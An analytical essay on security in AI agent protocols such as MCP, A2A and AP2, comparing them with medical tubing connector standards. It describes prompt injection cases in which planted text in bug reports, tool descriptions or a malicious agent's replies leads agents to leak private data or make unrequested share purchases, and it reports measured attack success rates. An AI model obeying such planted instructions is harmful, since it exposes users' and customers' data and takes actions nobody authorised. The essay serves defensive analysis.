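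Windsurf's case is closer to an unsafe combination of features. Letting an assistant edit files is useful, and so is starting the servers named in a file, but together they let a web page run commands. The product's design still mattered, since OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that GitHub's Copilot showed an explicit warning, while Windsurf ran the command without requiring a click.

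All 12 identifiers in OX's advisory are for products, not for MCP or its SDKs. This fits the cataloguing rules, since the specification can be used securely, but it doesn't rule out improvements to the SDK. The MCP project assigns identifiers for its own code while handling security reports, so a report that its maintainers reject is unlikely to get one that way.

A missing identifier is also weak evidence that a product is safe. Among the code editors and coding assistants in its study, OX obtained one only for Windsurf. The others required at least one click from the user, so their makers did not consider them vulnerable, even if the user couldn't tell what the click would allow. LangFlow has no identifier in the advisory either, although OX rates its flaw as critical and found more than 915 copies of the program on the public internet.

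## What agent standards leave to implementers, and what they could require

Anthropic told OX Security that developers were responsible for securing their own products, and MCP's specification had long divided the work in the same way. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the November 2025 version, sets out principles on user consent, data privacy, tool safety and sampling, which lets a server request output from the user's AI model. For example, users must understand what they agree to, and hosts must not pass on users' data without consent. The maintainers say there that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and recommend that builders handle consent, access controls and documentation themselves.

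"Cannot" could mean that no protocol could secure these things, that one could but only by imposing burdens builders and users wouldn't want to accept, or that a rule that is fairly easy to follow would provide much of the protection but nobody has written it. The right reading depends on the safeguard.

### Enforcing a rule and requiring it

A protocol can enforce a rule when the other party can detect a breach and refuse to continue. For example, an MCP server can compare a request's headers with its body and reject a mismatch. It can't tell whether the host asked the user before sending the request, because the message looks the same either way. If "enforce" means this kind of check, the maintainers are right that MCP can't enforce consent.

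But a specification can also require things the other party can't check, as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) already does. Under its chapter on tools, servers MUST validate their inputs, implement proper access controls, limit how often clients call them and sanitise what they return. A client can't observe most of this, so the difficulty of checking doesn't explain why asking the user is only a SHOULD. In a June 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, Mohiuddin writes that MCP has no binding security requirements. These four rules contradict that, although words like "proper" give builders a lot of discretion.

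The same list gives clients only recommendations. They SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs before sending them, check results before passing them to the model, and keep a log. Because the client is on the user's side of the connection, these include some of the rules that would protect users most directly, but builders are allowed to set them aside.

Standards have a decent reason to be this lenient, since some agents run unattended overnight and requiring a person to approve every call would exclude them. It would also produce so many dialogs that people would stop reading them. A rule that covered only some actions, such as deleting data or sending it to a new outside address, would exclude fewer agents and produce fewer dialogs. A tester could check compliance by connecting the application to a dummy server and seeing whether the dialog appears.

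### Which safeguards a protocol could require

No protocol can make users understand what they agree to. MCP's rule on one-click installation requires clients to display the complete command, which doesn't help users who can't read commands. A standard could at most require evidence that typical users understand the dialog, much as European law makes drug companies consult patients about the leaflets in medicine packets.

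Signing messages is possible but takes a lot of coordination. MCP relies on connection encryption, which protects a message in transit but leaves no lasting proof of who sent it. The NSA recommends adding cryptographic signatures and expiry times to each message. This takes very little computing. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message for such a scheme, while a language model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond. The hard part is deciding who vouches for the keys. Their scheme needs companies such as Anthropic and Cursor to issue certificates, recognise each other's and cancel compromised ones within hours. Even then, a signature on a malicious support ticket would prove only which service delivered it.

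Authorization, which determines who may do what on a server, is OPTIONAL under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Builders who follow that chapter must meet many absolute requirements. For example, a server MUST accept only access tokens issued for its own use. But a server with no login at all can also conform. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports a May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, which identified 7,973 live remote servers and found that 40.55% exposed tools without authentication.

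That is more than 3,200 servers, but not all of them are hazards, because a public weather service, for example, doesn't need a login. Requiring one everywhere would burden such services for no benefit. A narrower rule could be that a remote server MUST authenticate callers before it reveals private data or changes anything. This would exempt the weather service and clarify what "proper access controls" means.

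An audit log could help the firm with the leaked customer list work out which tool calls led to the leak. MCP already recommends keeping one and could easily require it. The July 2026 revision also documented standard labels for matching up the records of one request across the host, the SDK and the server, which the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) describes as "an audit spine". Guaranteeing that the log can be trusted would be much harder because, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, a log kept by ordinary software is only as trustworthy as whoever runs it. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's operator can't read or alter, but that would be a lot to require of every MCP server.

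MCP's clearest omission concerns tools that change after a user has approved them. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an assistant that could also read WhatsApp messages. The server presented a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a malicious one after its second use. Servers that offer change notices SHOULD notify subscribed clients when their tools change, but a malicious server can leave out the notice.

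The client doesn't need the server's cooperation, though. It can keep a copy of the description the user approved, compare it with the current one before each call, and ask for approval again if they differ. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a draft specification for software that checks traffic between clients and servers, already includes a comparison with an earlier baseline. MCP could make the client's check a MUST. Users would see some extra dialogs after harmless updates, and the check would miss a server that changed what a tool does without changing its description. But it would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration.

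### How the NSA divides the blame

The NSA published its guidance in May 2026, when the November 2025 version of MCP was current. It compares MCP to early web protocols and calls the design flexible and underspecified. The NSA finds several faults in the design. For example, MCP doesn't tie a session to anyone's identity, let the two sides exchange permissions based on a user's role, or set rules for renewing or cancelling access tokens. It also provides no way to isolate services that handle different kinds of data.

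The NSA's complaints about implementations often mirror these. Many builders leave out authentication, and those who include it often don't distinguish between people who may read data and people who may delete it. Many keep no log, or only a minimal one. Some deploy a simple server without restrictions and later connect it to sensitive data. In several of these cases, the specification makes a safeguard optional and builders skip it, so the standard is unsafe because of what it permits. But the NSA writes "many" without giving counts, so we can't tell from its guidance how likely an ordinary builder is to make a hazardous product.

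The NSA concludes that MCP's security is now "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", but the protocol could guarantee more. The NSA also asks for clearer specifications, and says the problems require work on everything from the protocol's design to long-term monitoring. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) also recommends changes to the protocol, which it is preparing with Anthropic and MCP's maintainers. Even MCP's own security policy acknowledges that many vulnerabilities stem from shared patterns, connection code or "spec-level behavior" that several SDKs implement in the same way.

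Most of the NSA's advice is nevertheless for organisations that use MCP. The NSA advises them to run tools with restricted permissions, filter outgoing traffic, separate tools that handle public data from those that handle sensitive data, and scan their networks for forgotten servers. This makes sense, since organisations can do all of this without waiting for a new version of the standard. The guidance is less convincing when it lists general problems with AI agents as problems with MCP. For example, it includes the risk that two agents interpret the same request differently, which could happen under any protocol.

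### Duties that moved in July 2026

The July revision addressed some of these complaints and gave application developers other work. Earlier versions recommended that a server ask the user questions only while handling a request from the client. Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate describes this as a new requirement. The protocol enforces this safeguard through its message format, since an `input_required` result can only be a reply to a client's request. A malicious server can still ask for something improper during a call, but the host can trace the question to that call.

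The rule that headers and body must agree also has a safety purpose. A company may put its servers behind a gateway that uses the header to decide which tools people can call. If the header could name one tool and the body another, the gateway might approve a search while the server deleted a file. The same revision lets servers choose inputs to be copied into headers, where any machine that handles the traffic can read them. Builders SHOULD NOT do this with passwords or personal data, but a server that does can still conform to the standard.

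A third change concerns clients that deal with many login services. In a mix-up attack, a malicious service tricks the client into handing over a code that an honest service issued. The client MUST now record which service it is using and compare this with the name in the reply. Login services SHOULD include their names, but they are not required to. If a service leaves out its name and hasn't advertised that it will send one, the client proceeds without this check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a future version. Model Context Protocol's release announcement says that the change "closes" the hole, which is too strong while clients can still proceed without the check.

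Removing sessions gave developers more to do. A shopping server could previously tie a basket to a session. Now it returns an identifier for the basket, called a handle, which the model includes in later calls. The server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the basket, because otherwise anyone who learns the handle might open it. The chapter on tools recommends this check and hard-to-guess handles that expire, but the advice isn't binding, and the protocol treats a handle as ordinary text. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that a handle with unlimited power only moves the risk from one layer to another.

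Akamai, a cloud and security company, credits the revision with eliminating protocol session hijacking. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, which draws on Akamai, somewhat overstates the change by emphasising that critical security duties have shifted to developers and operators. Developers already had much of this work because the old version left it to them to connect a session to an identity, as the NSA had complained. One new risk is that an injected instruction might cause the model to reveal handles, since they pass through it.

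The revision also deprecated sampling, which means that new products should not adopt it. Model Context Protocol's list of changes gives no reason, but suggests that servers call a model provider directly instead. With sampling, the request went through the host, which could show it to the user for approval. If a server calls the provider directly, the host can't do this, and the user may never learn what data the server sent. Deprecating sampling therefore closes one route for malicious prompts but also removes a point where the user could intervene.

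### Measuring what the protocol adds

Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure how much of the danger comes from MCP itself. They adapted 710 attack scenarios from two existing collections, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote 137 more. They tested these on agents built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2024. The agents called tools directly in one condition and reached equivalent tools through MCP servers in the other, with the same malicious text, prompting strategy and network delays in both. The researchers then repeated the tests with AttestMCP, a protocol extension they propose that adds certificates for servers, authenticated messages, labels showing where sampling requests come from, and limits on the flow of data between servers.

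| Type of attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in material a server provides | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompts sent through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Maloyan and Namiot summarise this as an increase of 23–41%, but these are percentage points, and the range omits the smallest increase, 16.6 points. The overall figures also need some caution, because only one of them matches the plain average of the three rates. Without MCP that average is 26.4%, as reported, but with MCP it is 53.7%, and including sampling would raise it further.

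A bigger problem is that the experiment doesn't explain the difference. A model normally receives text that the host prepares, not the protocol's messages. If the descriptions and results had been identical in both conditions, the attacks should have succeeded about equally often. The MCP condition must have presented something differently, but this may have been due to the host software rather than the protocol. Removing the suspected features one at a time would have helped to identify the cause.

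It is also unclear which version they tested. They refer to "v1.0" from December 2024, but MCP identifies its versions by date, and pgEdge's *MCP Specification Compliance* lists no such version. They probably tested the original version of 5 November 2024, because they describe a web connection method that the project deprecated in March 2025. Their example also has a server declaring sampling as one of its own features. In the November 2025 specification, a client may offer sampling to servers, so servers have no such route through a client that doesn't offer it.

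The results for AttestMCP have a similar difficulty. By default, it asks the user before data passes from one server to another, but the reported success rate of cross-server attacks against it is 8.7%, the same as when all such transfers were blocked in a separate test. In that test, asking the user reduced the rate only to 31.7%. Blocking all transfers also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. The tests assumed that users read each request carefully, which Maloyan and Namiot admit is optimistic.

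So the experiment gives some evidence that MCP can make attacks more effective, but not a reliable estimate of how much it does so with today's models and protocol. The July revision deprecated sampling, the attack route with the highest success rate, although sampling will keep working for at least a year. The revision didn't add certificates for servers or mandatory limits on data passing between them, so those criticisms still apply.

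### Is prompt injection the standard's fault?

About a quarter of the attacks in the experiment succeeded without MCP, which supports the view that the models are at fault. A model that never followed instructions in a support ticket would have kept the firm's customer list safe under the same standard. Attacks through sampling also succeeded less often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.3%) than against Llama (72.1%).

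But people writing an agent standard have to plan for the models in actual use, just as people writing a login standard have to plan for intruders. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) argues that a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted power to run commands leak data, whether or not it got that power through MCP. MCP adds "the ease of assembling the chain", according to the post. A standard that makes risky connections more common can increase the number of leaks even if each connection is no more dangerous than before.

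The standard also affects what information the host receives. The firm's ticket service accepted tickets from strangers, but it had no standard way to report this to the host. MCP lets servers attach notes to their results about the intended audience, the priority and the time of the last change, but none of these notes identifies who wrote the text. If the standard included a label for text from outsiders, a host could require approval before an agent that had read such text sent customer records anywhere. A malicious server could falsify the label, but the ticket service in the example was not malicious.

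This proposal fits the end-to-end argument, since the host would still make the decision and the server would only supply information that the host lacks. Although the tendency to obey planted text is a fault in the models, the missing label is a weakness in the standard, and the standard's maintainers could add the label without waiting for better models.

### Identity in A2A

A2A is stricter than MCP about identity. Version 0.3 of its specification, released in July 2025, requires production deployments to use encrypted web connections. It also requires an agent's server to authenticate every incoming request using the method declared in the agent's card. The card can carry a digital signature, which lets other agents check that nobody has altered the card.

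However, the card doesn't have to declare a login method, and signing it is optional. An agent that accepts requests from anyone can therefore conform, so the difference from MCP is smaller than it looks. Knowing who sent a message also doesn't make it safe to act on. The A2A project warns developers who use its sample code to treat everything from an outside agent as untrusted, including its card, which could contain a prompt injection. As with MCP, developers have to work out how to do that.

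### Signed mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes further by creating evidence of what users authorised. Its central idea is the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what they agreed to. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, as an extension to A2A and MCP for purchases.

Suppose someone asks an agent to find running shoes. In Google's original design, the merchant signs an offer that lists the shoes and the price. The user reviews it and signs a cart mandate approving that exact purchase. If the user won't be present, they can sign an intent mandate beforehand with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent can buy the shoes when an offer meets those conditions. The bank and the card network receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

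AttestMCP authenticates messages with a secret key that both parties share, so either could have produced the code attached to a message. A mandate instead carries a signature that only the holder of the user's private key should be able to make. If the user later disputes the payment, a bank can check the signature without trusting the agent or the merchant.

A mandate can't show that the user understood the purchase. If a malicious web page misleads the agent into choosing a poor pair of shoes and the user signs without looking closely, the record will count against the user. An intent mandate with broad conditions also allows many purchases that an attacker could steer the agent into making. But a mandate can prevent some harm as well as record it, because a payment company can refuse a purchase that exceeds what the user signed for.

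Payments are a natural place to start, since banks and merchants already need evidence to decide who bears the loss from a disputed purchase. The same idea could apply to the firm's email service. Signing every message would be tedious, but the firm could sign a mandate that lets the agent email customers about their own tickets. The service could then refuse to send the customer list to a stranger, even if text in a ticket had led the model to attempt it.

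## When each part is safe and the combination is not

A mandate would protect the firm's customers only if somebody had first noticed that tickets, records and email were dangerous together. Hospitals had a similar problem with tubing. For decades, patients died because tubes with no defects were too easy to connect to one another, and the main remedy was to change the standard.

### A connector that fitted almost everything

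The Luer connector is a small tapered joint for syringes and medical tubes. Manufacturers used it on drips, feeding tubes, breathing equipment, spinal needles and blood pressure cuffs, so people could join unrelated lines. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Examples of Medical Device Misconnections* describes an emergency patient with an intravenous (IV) line and an automatic blood pressure cuff. The cuff's tube came off when she went to the bathroom, and her spouse later attached it to the IV line by mistake. The machine pumped about 15 millilitres of air into her bloodstream, which killed her. Nothing in the account suggests that the cuff or the line was defective.

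The Joint Commission's *Managing risk during transition to new ISO tubing connector standards* (2014), an alert from the body that accredits US hospitals, cites 116 published cases in which liquid food went into an IV line, 21 of them fatal. ISMP's *Survey results reveal tubing misconnections are common and underreported*, a 2024 article from a US medication safety institute, adds 96 later cases. It also cites 133 misconnections between 1999 and 2019 that involved lines to the spine and killed 26 people. The true numbers are probably much higher. In a survey of 261 clinicians about misconnections and near misses, respondents said that 79% of the incidents had not been reported to any outside body, or that they didn't know whether they had been.

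Somebody made a mistake in each case, and The Joint Commission lists tiredness, poor lighting and tangled tubes among the causes. But it also blames the connector for making unrelated tubes too easy to join. *User behavior during functional testing of the ventilator*, a German study, notes that the literature reported problems with Luer connections in 1968, and that fifty years later medicine was still far from replacing them.

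The remedy is ISO 80369, a series of international standards that gives different uses connectors whose shapes don't fit each other. Drips and injections keep the Luer connector, feeding tubes get one called ENFit, and spinal and nerve-block procedures get one called NRFit. *Implementation of NRFit™* (HSE, 2025), an alert from Ireland's health service, traces the series to work in 2010 by experts from 31 countries. *Improving safety in regional anaesthesia* (Moore and Narayanan, 2025) explains that NRFit is 20% narrower than Luer, and that its tip is level with the surrounding collar, whereas a Luer tip sticks out. The two are virtually impossible to join, but any maker's NRFit syringe still fits any maker's NRFit needle.

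The old connector was unsafe because its compatibility allowed dangerous combinations, so making each tube stronger or cleaner would not have helped. The change had to come through a shared standard rather than from one manufacturer, because a syringe with a new shape is useless until somebody makes a needle to match.

### How well the new connectors have worked

Adoption has been slow and uneven. KFF Health News' *Promising Greater Safety, A Tiny Widget Creates Chaos For Tube Feeders* reports that 28% of US hospitals had switched to ENFit in 2018. By 2024, according to ISMP, the suppliers' trade association estimated that ENFit adoption was more than 60% in the United States and nearly 100% in Europe. It also estimated that NRFit adoption was complete in Japan and more than 65% in the United Kingdom, but the first US hospital to use NRFit for epidurals (drug infusions near the spinal cord)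 didn't switch until July 2024. NHS England's *National Patient Safety Alert* set a deadline of 31 January 2025, with exceptions where no suitable product exists. Ireland's deadline is November 2027.

There is less evidence that the connectors have reduced harm. Moore and Narayanan report that some centres had no wrong-site injections in the two years after they adopted NRFit. But a national audit published in 2009 found only nine cases of drugs wrongly injected near the spine, so a single hospital could easily go two years without one by chance. A better test may come from the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *NAP8*, a UK audit that was under way in 2026. Its reporting rules include wrong-route drug errors whether or not they hurt anyone (Royal College of Anaesthetists, 2025).

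The connectors can't stop every such error. HSE reviewed 20 Irish incidents from 2023 and 2024 in which staff connected a drug to the wrong line, and judged that NRFit might have prevented seven. *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid*, a case report, points out that a special connector doesn't help if someone fills the right syringe from the wrong vial.

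People also work around the barrier. HSIB, which investigated safety failures in England's health service, described a nine-year-old who was about to have a kidney biopsy. A nurse used a purple oral syringe to draw up a sedative meant to be swallowed. A doctor tried to attach the syringe to the child's IV line, but it wouldn't fit. The doctors didn't know this meant the drug shouldn't go into a vein, so a colleague transferred it to a syringe that did fit. The first doctor noticed the mistake when some of the drug spilled and was sticky and smelled sweet. The child recovered.

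Incompatibility can also cause harm. KFF Health News interviewed families who put home-blended food through feeding tubes and found that the food would barely move through ENFit's narrower opening. One study found that ENFit syringes gave the wrong dose about a fifth of the time, which matters most for tiny babies. Critics also said that ENFit would not have prevented any of the 23 feeding-tube misconnections reported to the FDA between 2005 and 2016. Anyone comparing a standard with a safer alternative therefore has to include the harms that the alternative introduces.

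### Can a standard be unsafe if only systems are?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that accidents often happen when every part works as intended. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she writes that "safety is a system property, not a component property". As Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014) explains the idea, failures usually come from several events and unintended interactions, rarely from one broken part.

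One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators think that unfolding the craft's legs during descent produced a brief, normal signal. The software took this as a sign of landing, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their specifications. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a presentation that uses Leveson's accident model, adds that requirements can also make software unsafe by omitting something safety depends on.

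This seems to count against calling a standard unsafe. Leveson says that nobody can call a valve safe without knowing how the plant uses it. By the same reasoning, a connector design is neither safe nor unsafe until someone builds a system with it, so calling the design itself unsafe is a category mistake.

But a standard, unlike a valve, affects which systems people build, because it makes some combinations easy and others hard. With Luer connectors, attaching a feeding tube to a vein took no more effort than attaching it to the stomach. The new standards make the wrong connection nearly impossible, even with the same staff, patients and fluids. Leveson's own approach supports this reply, since it explains accidents by a failure to enforce limits on how parts interact, and a connector standard is one way to set such limits. Calling a standard unsafe is then a claim about the systems people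 are likely to build with it.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to a dangerous combination of capabilities in AI agents. An agent is at risk of leaking data if it can read private data, read text that strangers can write, and send data out. A stranger can then write text that instructs the agent to fetch the data and send it. If any one of the three capabilities is missing, this kind of theft fails, because the agent has nothing to steal, receives no instructions from the thief or can't deliver the data. In the firm's example, each of the three services provides one of these capabilities.

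Willison criticised MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, which makes it easy to combine all three by accident. The ability to send data out is the hardest to spot. Even a tool that only fetches web pages can do it, because the agent can put data in the address it requests. The rule also covers only theft, so it doesn't address planted text that leads an agent to delete files, which can happen without any data leaving.

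Invariant Labs, a Swiss security company, had already demonstrated the problem twice that spring. In its WhatsApp demonstration, a malicious server changed its description after installation. The new description led the assistant to read the user's messages through the legitimate WhatsApp server and send them to the attacker through that same server, so the malicious server never handled the messages. Another version needed no malicious server, because the instructions arrived in an ordinary message from a stranger.

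The second demonstration used GitHub, where programmers keep both public and private code. A stranger posted a bug report in a user's public project. When the user asked an agent to look through the reports, text planted in that one led the agent to collect details from the user's private projects and publish them in the public one. Invariant said that the fault was not in the GitHub server's code and that GitHub couldn't fix it alone.

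The GitHub case differs from the firm's because one server supplied all three ingredients. Its maker was in a position to see the danger and could, for example, have offered a mode that limits each session to one project. The WhatsApp server also supplied both the private data and the means of sending it out. Both demonstrations show that such leaks are possible, but not how often they happen.

### Sixty risky combinations

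Suppose a company connects one agent to 12 services. Four hold private data, three bring in text from strangers, and five can send data out. One service from each group is enough to complete Willison's combination, so there are 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 risky sets of three. If the company adds an inbox that strangers can write to, the number rises to 4 × 4 × 5 = 80.

The maker of any one service can't see these triples because it doesn't know what else a customer has connected. Each private-data service, for example, belongs to 15 of the original 60. One of MCP's design goals is that servers shouldn't be able to inspect each other. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents a server from detecting that it is part of a risky triple.

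The host can list all 12 services but can't easily determine which group each belongs to. MCP has an optional note that marks a tool as dealing with the outside world, but the note doesn't distinguish tools that read strangers' text from tools that send data to strangers.

Inspecting servers one at a time doesn't solve this. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six public registries. They built a program that checks a server's code and tool descriptions before anyone connects it, and ran it on servers from the four registries that only link to code stored elsewhere. It found 833 servers with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious descriptions. The small number of suspicious descriptions is mildly reassuring about openly malicious servers. But legitimate ticket, records and email services would all pass such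 a check, and the firm would still lose its customer list when they were used together.

Li and Gao also found that someone else can take over a server without its users noticing. Some registry pages exposed the owner's access credentials, and some linked to accounts that a stranger could claim after the owner had moved or deleted them. They also tested four popular hosts, with up to three AI models each. The hosts carried out the models' tool calls without independently checking them. They even called a tool that no longer existed but still appeared in the conversation's history. The host is the only program that can see the whole combination, but these hosts did not use that access to check what the model did with it.

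### Harm that crosses between protocols

An agent may receive dangerous text through one protocol and act on it through another. Suppose a travel agent program uses A2A to ask a hotel's agent about rooms and MCP to read the customer's passport details. If the hotel's agent has been compromised, its reply can contain instructions to send the passport details back with the booking. The A2A message and the MCP call are both valid, and neither specification covers what the program does between them.

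Researchers in Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security group demonstrated something close to this in late 2025. A malicious agent talking to a financial assistant over A2A slipped extra instructions into their exchange and got the assistant to buy shares its user hadn't asked for. The researchers did not present this as a flaw in A2A itself. If the assistant had placed its trades through an MCP server, that server would have received an ordinary order from a client with permission to trade.

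A check on one protocol can miss many risky combinations. Suppose the company's agent in the count above also talks to two outside agents over A2A. Each outside agent can both supply strangers' text and receive data sent out, so the number of risky combinations rises to 4 × 5 × 7 = 140, including eight in which one outside agent does both. A tool that examined only the MCP connections would find 60 of them.

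A label for text from outsiders would therefore have to stay with the text when it passes from one protocol to the other. The host could attach its own label when a message arrives, but it would need to know where the text came from before the other agent passed it on. That would require an agreement between the two projects, much as the makers of feeding tubes and drips had to agree on connectors that wouldn't fit each other.

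### What a click can authorise

If neither the standard nor the server's maker controls the combination, the user has to decide, usually by allowing or refusing a tool call when prompted. *Systematization of Knowledge* describes human approval as the main defence against the risks of agents, and often the only one.

A user can use a prompt to give an agent authority the user already has. An employee who may email customers can let an agent send a particular email, and clicking "allow" records that decision. But clicking doesn't give the employee any knowledge they lack, and the employee can't give permission on behalf of the customers in the list, who never see a prompt. How much responsibility the employee takes on by clicking is a separate question.

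Approval prompts also tend to cover one call at a time, while the danger is in the sequence. Reading a ticket and looking up a customer each seem harmless. Only the last call, which sends the data, looks odd, and only if the prompt clearly shows what is going where. In Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration, the user could approve the outgoing message without seeing the stolen text, which was out of view unless they scrolled sideways. When the company in the earlier count adds its extra inbox, the user approves one new service and probably doesn't realise that this creates 20 new risky triples.

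Many people stop answering approval prompts altogether. Li and Gao report that hosts ask before each call by default but also offer an automatic mode, which can cover every tool on every server. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among the most experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may instead have been supervising by watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That can suit programming, where a person can often undo a mistake, but it doesn't help once the agent has sent an email.

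Anthropic said in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't show that users click without reading, though people often cite such figures as proof. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. It would be more useful to know the share of harmful requests that users approve. Researchers could measure this by mixing fake harmful requests in with the real ones, as airports do when they project images of weapons into baggage scans.

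Medicine has more experience with this kind of safeguard. Moore and Narayanan describe a ranking of safety measures that puts equipment design first, then barriers such as cross-checking drugs, then limiting the damage, and finally training. Training comes last because it relies on tired or distracted people never making mistakes. A consent prompt is a kind of cross-check, but how well it works depends on how carefully the person reads it. This is another reason to reserve prompts for a few risky actions. Each prompt should name the data and the recipient.

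### Separation in a standard made for connecting

A standard that exists to connect things can keep some of them apart without defeating its purpose. The new medical connector standards still let any maker's feeding pump work with any maker's feeding tube, but they removed the ability to connect tubes that almost nobody had a good reason to join.

An agent standard could do something similar. Servers would have to declare whether they hold private data, bring in strangers' text or can send data out, and a host would treat any server that declared nothing as doing all three. The host would then have to keep the three apart by default. In October 2025, Meta proposed a similar rule for agent designers, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under it, an agent should have at most two of the three powers in one session, and a person should supervise any agent that needs all three. Meta's third power includes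 changing things as well as sending data, so the rule also covers deleting files, which Willison's leaves out.

For the firm, this could mean an agent that reads tickets and records but can't send anything. It would draft each reply, and an employee would check it and press send. There would be no risky triples, but each ticket would take a few seconds of the employee's time. An agent meant to answer customers overnight couldn't work this way.

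The comparison with tubing is weakest here, because liquid food never belongs in a vein, but a customer's address may belong in one email and not in the next. A rule based on kinds of service will therefore block many legitimate tasks, as Maloyan and Namiot found when they stopped all data from passing between servers. Users would also be tempted to copy text from one agent to another by hand, much as the doctors moved the sedative to a syringe that fitted.

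A finer method tracks the data instead of separating the services. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that plans its actions from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. The system records where each piece of data came from and checks this against a policy before every tool call, so a customer's address could go to that customer but not to a stranger. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection.

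That is a modest loss, but someone has to write the policies, and the guarantees are only as good as those policies. Most of the work also happens inside the host. Besides a label for outsiders' text, the standard could require each server to state who may receive its data, so each host's builders wouldn't have to work this out for every server.

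## How to divide the duties among writers, builders, deployers and users

A rule that every server must state who may receive its data would create work for the people who write the standard, build the servers and build the hosts. The standard's safety without that rule is only one factor in whether they should do the work. People arguing about a leak often confuse three questions: whether the standard is unsafe, who should prevent harm, and who is to blame once harm has happened.

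The 2017 Wi-Fi flaw shows that whether a standard is unsafe, who must fix it and who is to blame are separate questions. The standard was unsafe, since nearly every phone that followed it exposed its owner's messages. Phone makers had to act because only they could send out updates, and the standard's maintainers had to correct the text. But probably nobody deserved blame for the original mistake, since experts had studied the exchange and proved parts of it secure without noticing the flaw.

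Suppose a standard's writers learn that one ambiguous sentence leads 300 builders a year to leave out a password check, and they could fix it in an afternoon. They should fix it, even if Pitt is right that sentences can't carry values. An unsafe standard doesn't excuse a reckless deployer, either. If a company reads a warning about the standard, ignores it and puts its payroll system on the open internet, the company is to blame for any harm that results. The writers may also be to blame, but that needn't make the company less so.

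Pitt, Miller and Heyndels disagree about which belief makes designers more careful, but their dispute also doesn't settle how much work writers, builders, deployers and users each have to do.

Who must pay compensation is a separate question from who is responsible for the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with legal liability. An insurer, for example, may have to pay for a fire that it neither caused nor could have prevented.

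### Four grounds for giving someone a duty

The most obvious basis for dividing the duties is control over the hazard. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, it makes no sense to blame people for an accident they couldn't have avoided by acting differently. A standard's maintainers can change its text and SDKs, product makers can change their software, and deployers can change permissions. But control is a poor basis when the person who has it can't recognize the danger. The employee who clicks "allow" has the last chance to stop an email, but may not know that it contains the customer list. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that accountability is coherent only if the same party has both knowledge and control.

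Knowledge of the setting is a reason to place the duty on the deployer. The firm knew that its customer list should stay private, while the people who wrote the standard had never heard of the firm. But Reed and colleagues point out that no one in an AI supply chain has all the relevant information. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them, and users have the opposite problem. Suppliers keep some risks confidential and overlook others, and some risks appear only when products are combined. Basing the duty on what people know would also reward them for not looking for risks. The duty should depend on what a competent person in their position would find out.

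Another approach is to give the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in a 1970 book on accident law. In *Neologisms Revisited*, a look back at the book, Calabresi (2005) lists four ways to reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions. The law can prohibit the behaviour, charge people who are at fault, put the cost on the party best placed to decide about precautions, or put it on whoever can best find that party. Prohibition requires the most knowledge from the authority, and each later option requires less. Calabresi adds that only evidence can show which works best in a given case. A MUST in a specification resembles a prohibition, so the specification's writers need good reason to think the precaution is nearly always worth its cost.

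The cheapest way to prevent harm may be unfair. Calabresi asked why people automatically treat a collision between a car and a pedestrian as a cost of driving and not of walking. Similarly, the firm's customers might have prevented the leak most cheaply by withholding their details, but hardly anyone would say they had a duty to. Calabresi admits that his 1970 book dealt inadequately with justice.

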